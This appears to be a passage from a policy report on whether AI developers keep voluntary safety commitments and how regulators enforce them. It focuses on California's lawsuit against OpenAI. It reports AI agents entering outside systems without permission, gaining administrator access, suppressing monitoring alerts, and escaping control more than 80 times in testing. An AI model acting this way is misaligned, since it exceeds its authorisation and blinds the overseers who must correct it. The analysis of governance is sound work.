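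OpenAI came first with 83.3%, Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which have now signed the Trump accord. The other five together earned about eight of the 48 possible points on the three questions covering this subject.

These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Seven of the eight commitments did not require a company to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some zeros also mean little, since Wang and colleagues acknowledge that strict weight security is an odd demand to make of companies that mostly don't develop models, and Meta gave many of its weights away. A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed a company's behavior, because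 OpenAI might have done the same things without promising to. The study is good evidence that after more than a year the public still couldn't tell whether companies had kept their commitments, but only weak evidence that companies broke them.

Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that are precise, fit the company making them and let the public verify the result. The 2026 accord improves on its predecessor in one way, by providing for an outside auditor. It is still vague about what counts as "robust" controls, and it applies the same four points to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as to OpenAI.

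Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a harder test of voluntary promises, because keeping it could have been very expensive. The company had pledged to pause if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities before the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, saying it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

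Other companies have kept their frameworks but interpreted them loosely. Under its framework, xAI would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model with a rate of 71.9% and said the limit did not apply to coding models. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards that critics thought its framework required, and said the wording was ambiguous. No outside body could settle either dispute before the models were released.

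Companies have also made sacrifices voluntarily, such as OpenAI's pauses in training and Anthropic's decision to let METR in. They seem most willing to act after a frightening incident or when they expect to gain trust. A promise to stop while competitors continue is much harder to keep. Anthropic had made the strongest such promise, and gave this reason for withdrawing it.

A law modelled on SB 53 would not have preserved the pledge, because it would let a developer change its framework as long as the developer published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has the same rule, although a changed framework would still have to meet the government's minimum requirements. To hold a company to a promise to pause, the law itself would have to set the conditions for pausing and apply them to the company's competitors too.

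### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has the strongest legal tools for examining training. Since August 2026 it has been able to request documents and information from developers, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and fine a company that refuses or gives a misleading answer. Its requests can cover documents on the training process and on what the developer designed the model to optimise for.

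In the United States, enforcement has relied on older laws. Reuters reported in September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The FTC can demand internal records, but it has to show that a company broke the law, and training a model carelessly is not in itself deceptive. The FTC can build a case more easily when a company's records contradict a specific public claim it has made.

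State officials have moved faster. After the break-in, a coalition of attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Office of Attorney General Sunday. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that he did so even though the AI industry had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

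According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta alleges under California's Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also calls its conduct a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a whole community, and argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The complaint says that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June and that its agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

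Bonta's figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure does not mean there were 80 cyberattacks.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions. His objection that the suit singles out OpenAI has some force, since Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests. But if the court finds that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading, other companies' failures would not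 make them true.

The suit shows that general law can apply to a developer's internal conduct before release. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Before trial, each side can normally demand documents and question witnesses under oath, so Bonta's lawyers might see internal messages that OpenAI has not made available to its embedded assessors.

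The penalties are harder to predict. Bonta seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and he has named two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted each misleading message separately. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. OpenAI's largest penalties may therefore come from what it told the public about safety and how often it did so, rather than from the break-in.

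Litigation is also slow. California counties and cities sued lead paint makers for public nuisance in 2000 and settled in 2019. No court has yet ruled on any of Bonta's allegations, and by the time one does, OpenAI will probably have replaced every model in the complaint.

A more immediate effect may be that companies disclose less. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and an OpenAI study finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude, as they could from the lawsuit over Meta's use of Books3, that publishing less is safer. Laws that require every developer to report incidents would weaken this reasoning, because not reporting would also be risky.

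Safety frameworks offer a way to compare promises with laws, because large developers published them voluntarily before 2026, when SB 53 made following them compulsory. An auditor with access to company records could take each commitment in the 2025 versions, such as running a certain test before release, and check whether the company kept it in 2025 and in 2026. Using the 2025 wording for both years would stop a company from improving its score by weakening its promises. If companies kept nearly all of their commitments in both years, developer discretion would look much better than its critics claim. If they kept far more in 2026, that would suggest that even a $1 million fine changes behaviour, though the auditor would have to allow for the effect of the Hugging Face break-in, perhaps by looking only at the first half of that year. If companies broke many of their commitments in both years,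 legislators would need larger penalties, regular audits or the power to stop a training run.
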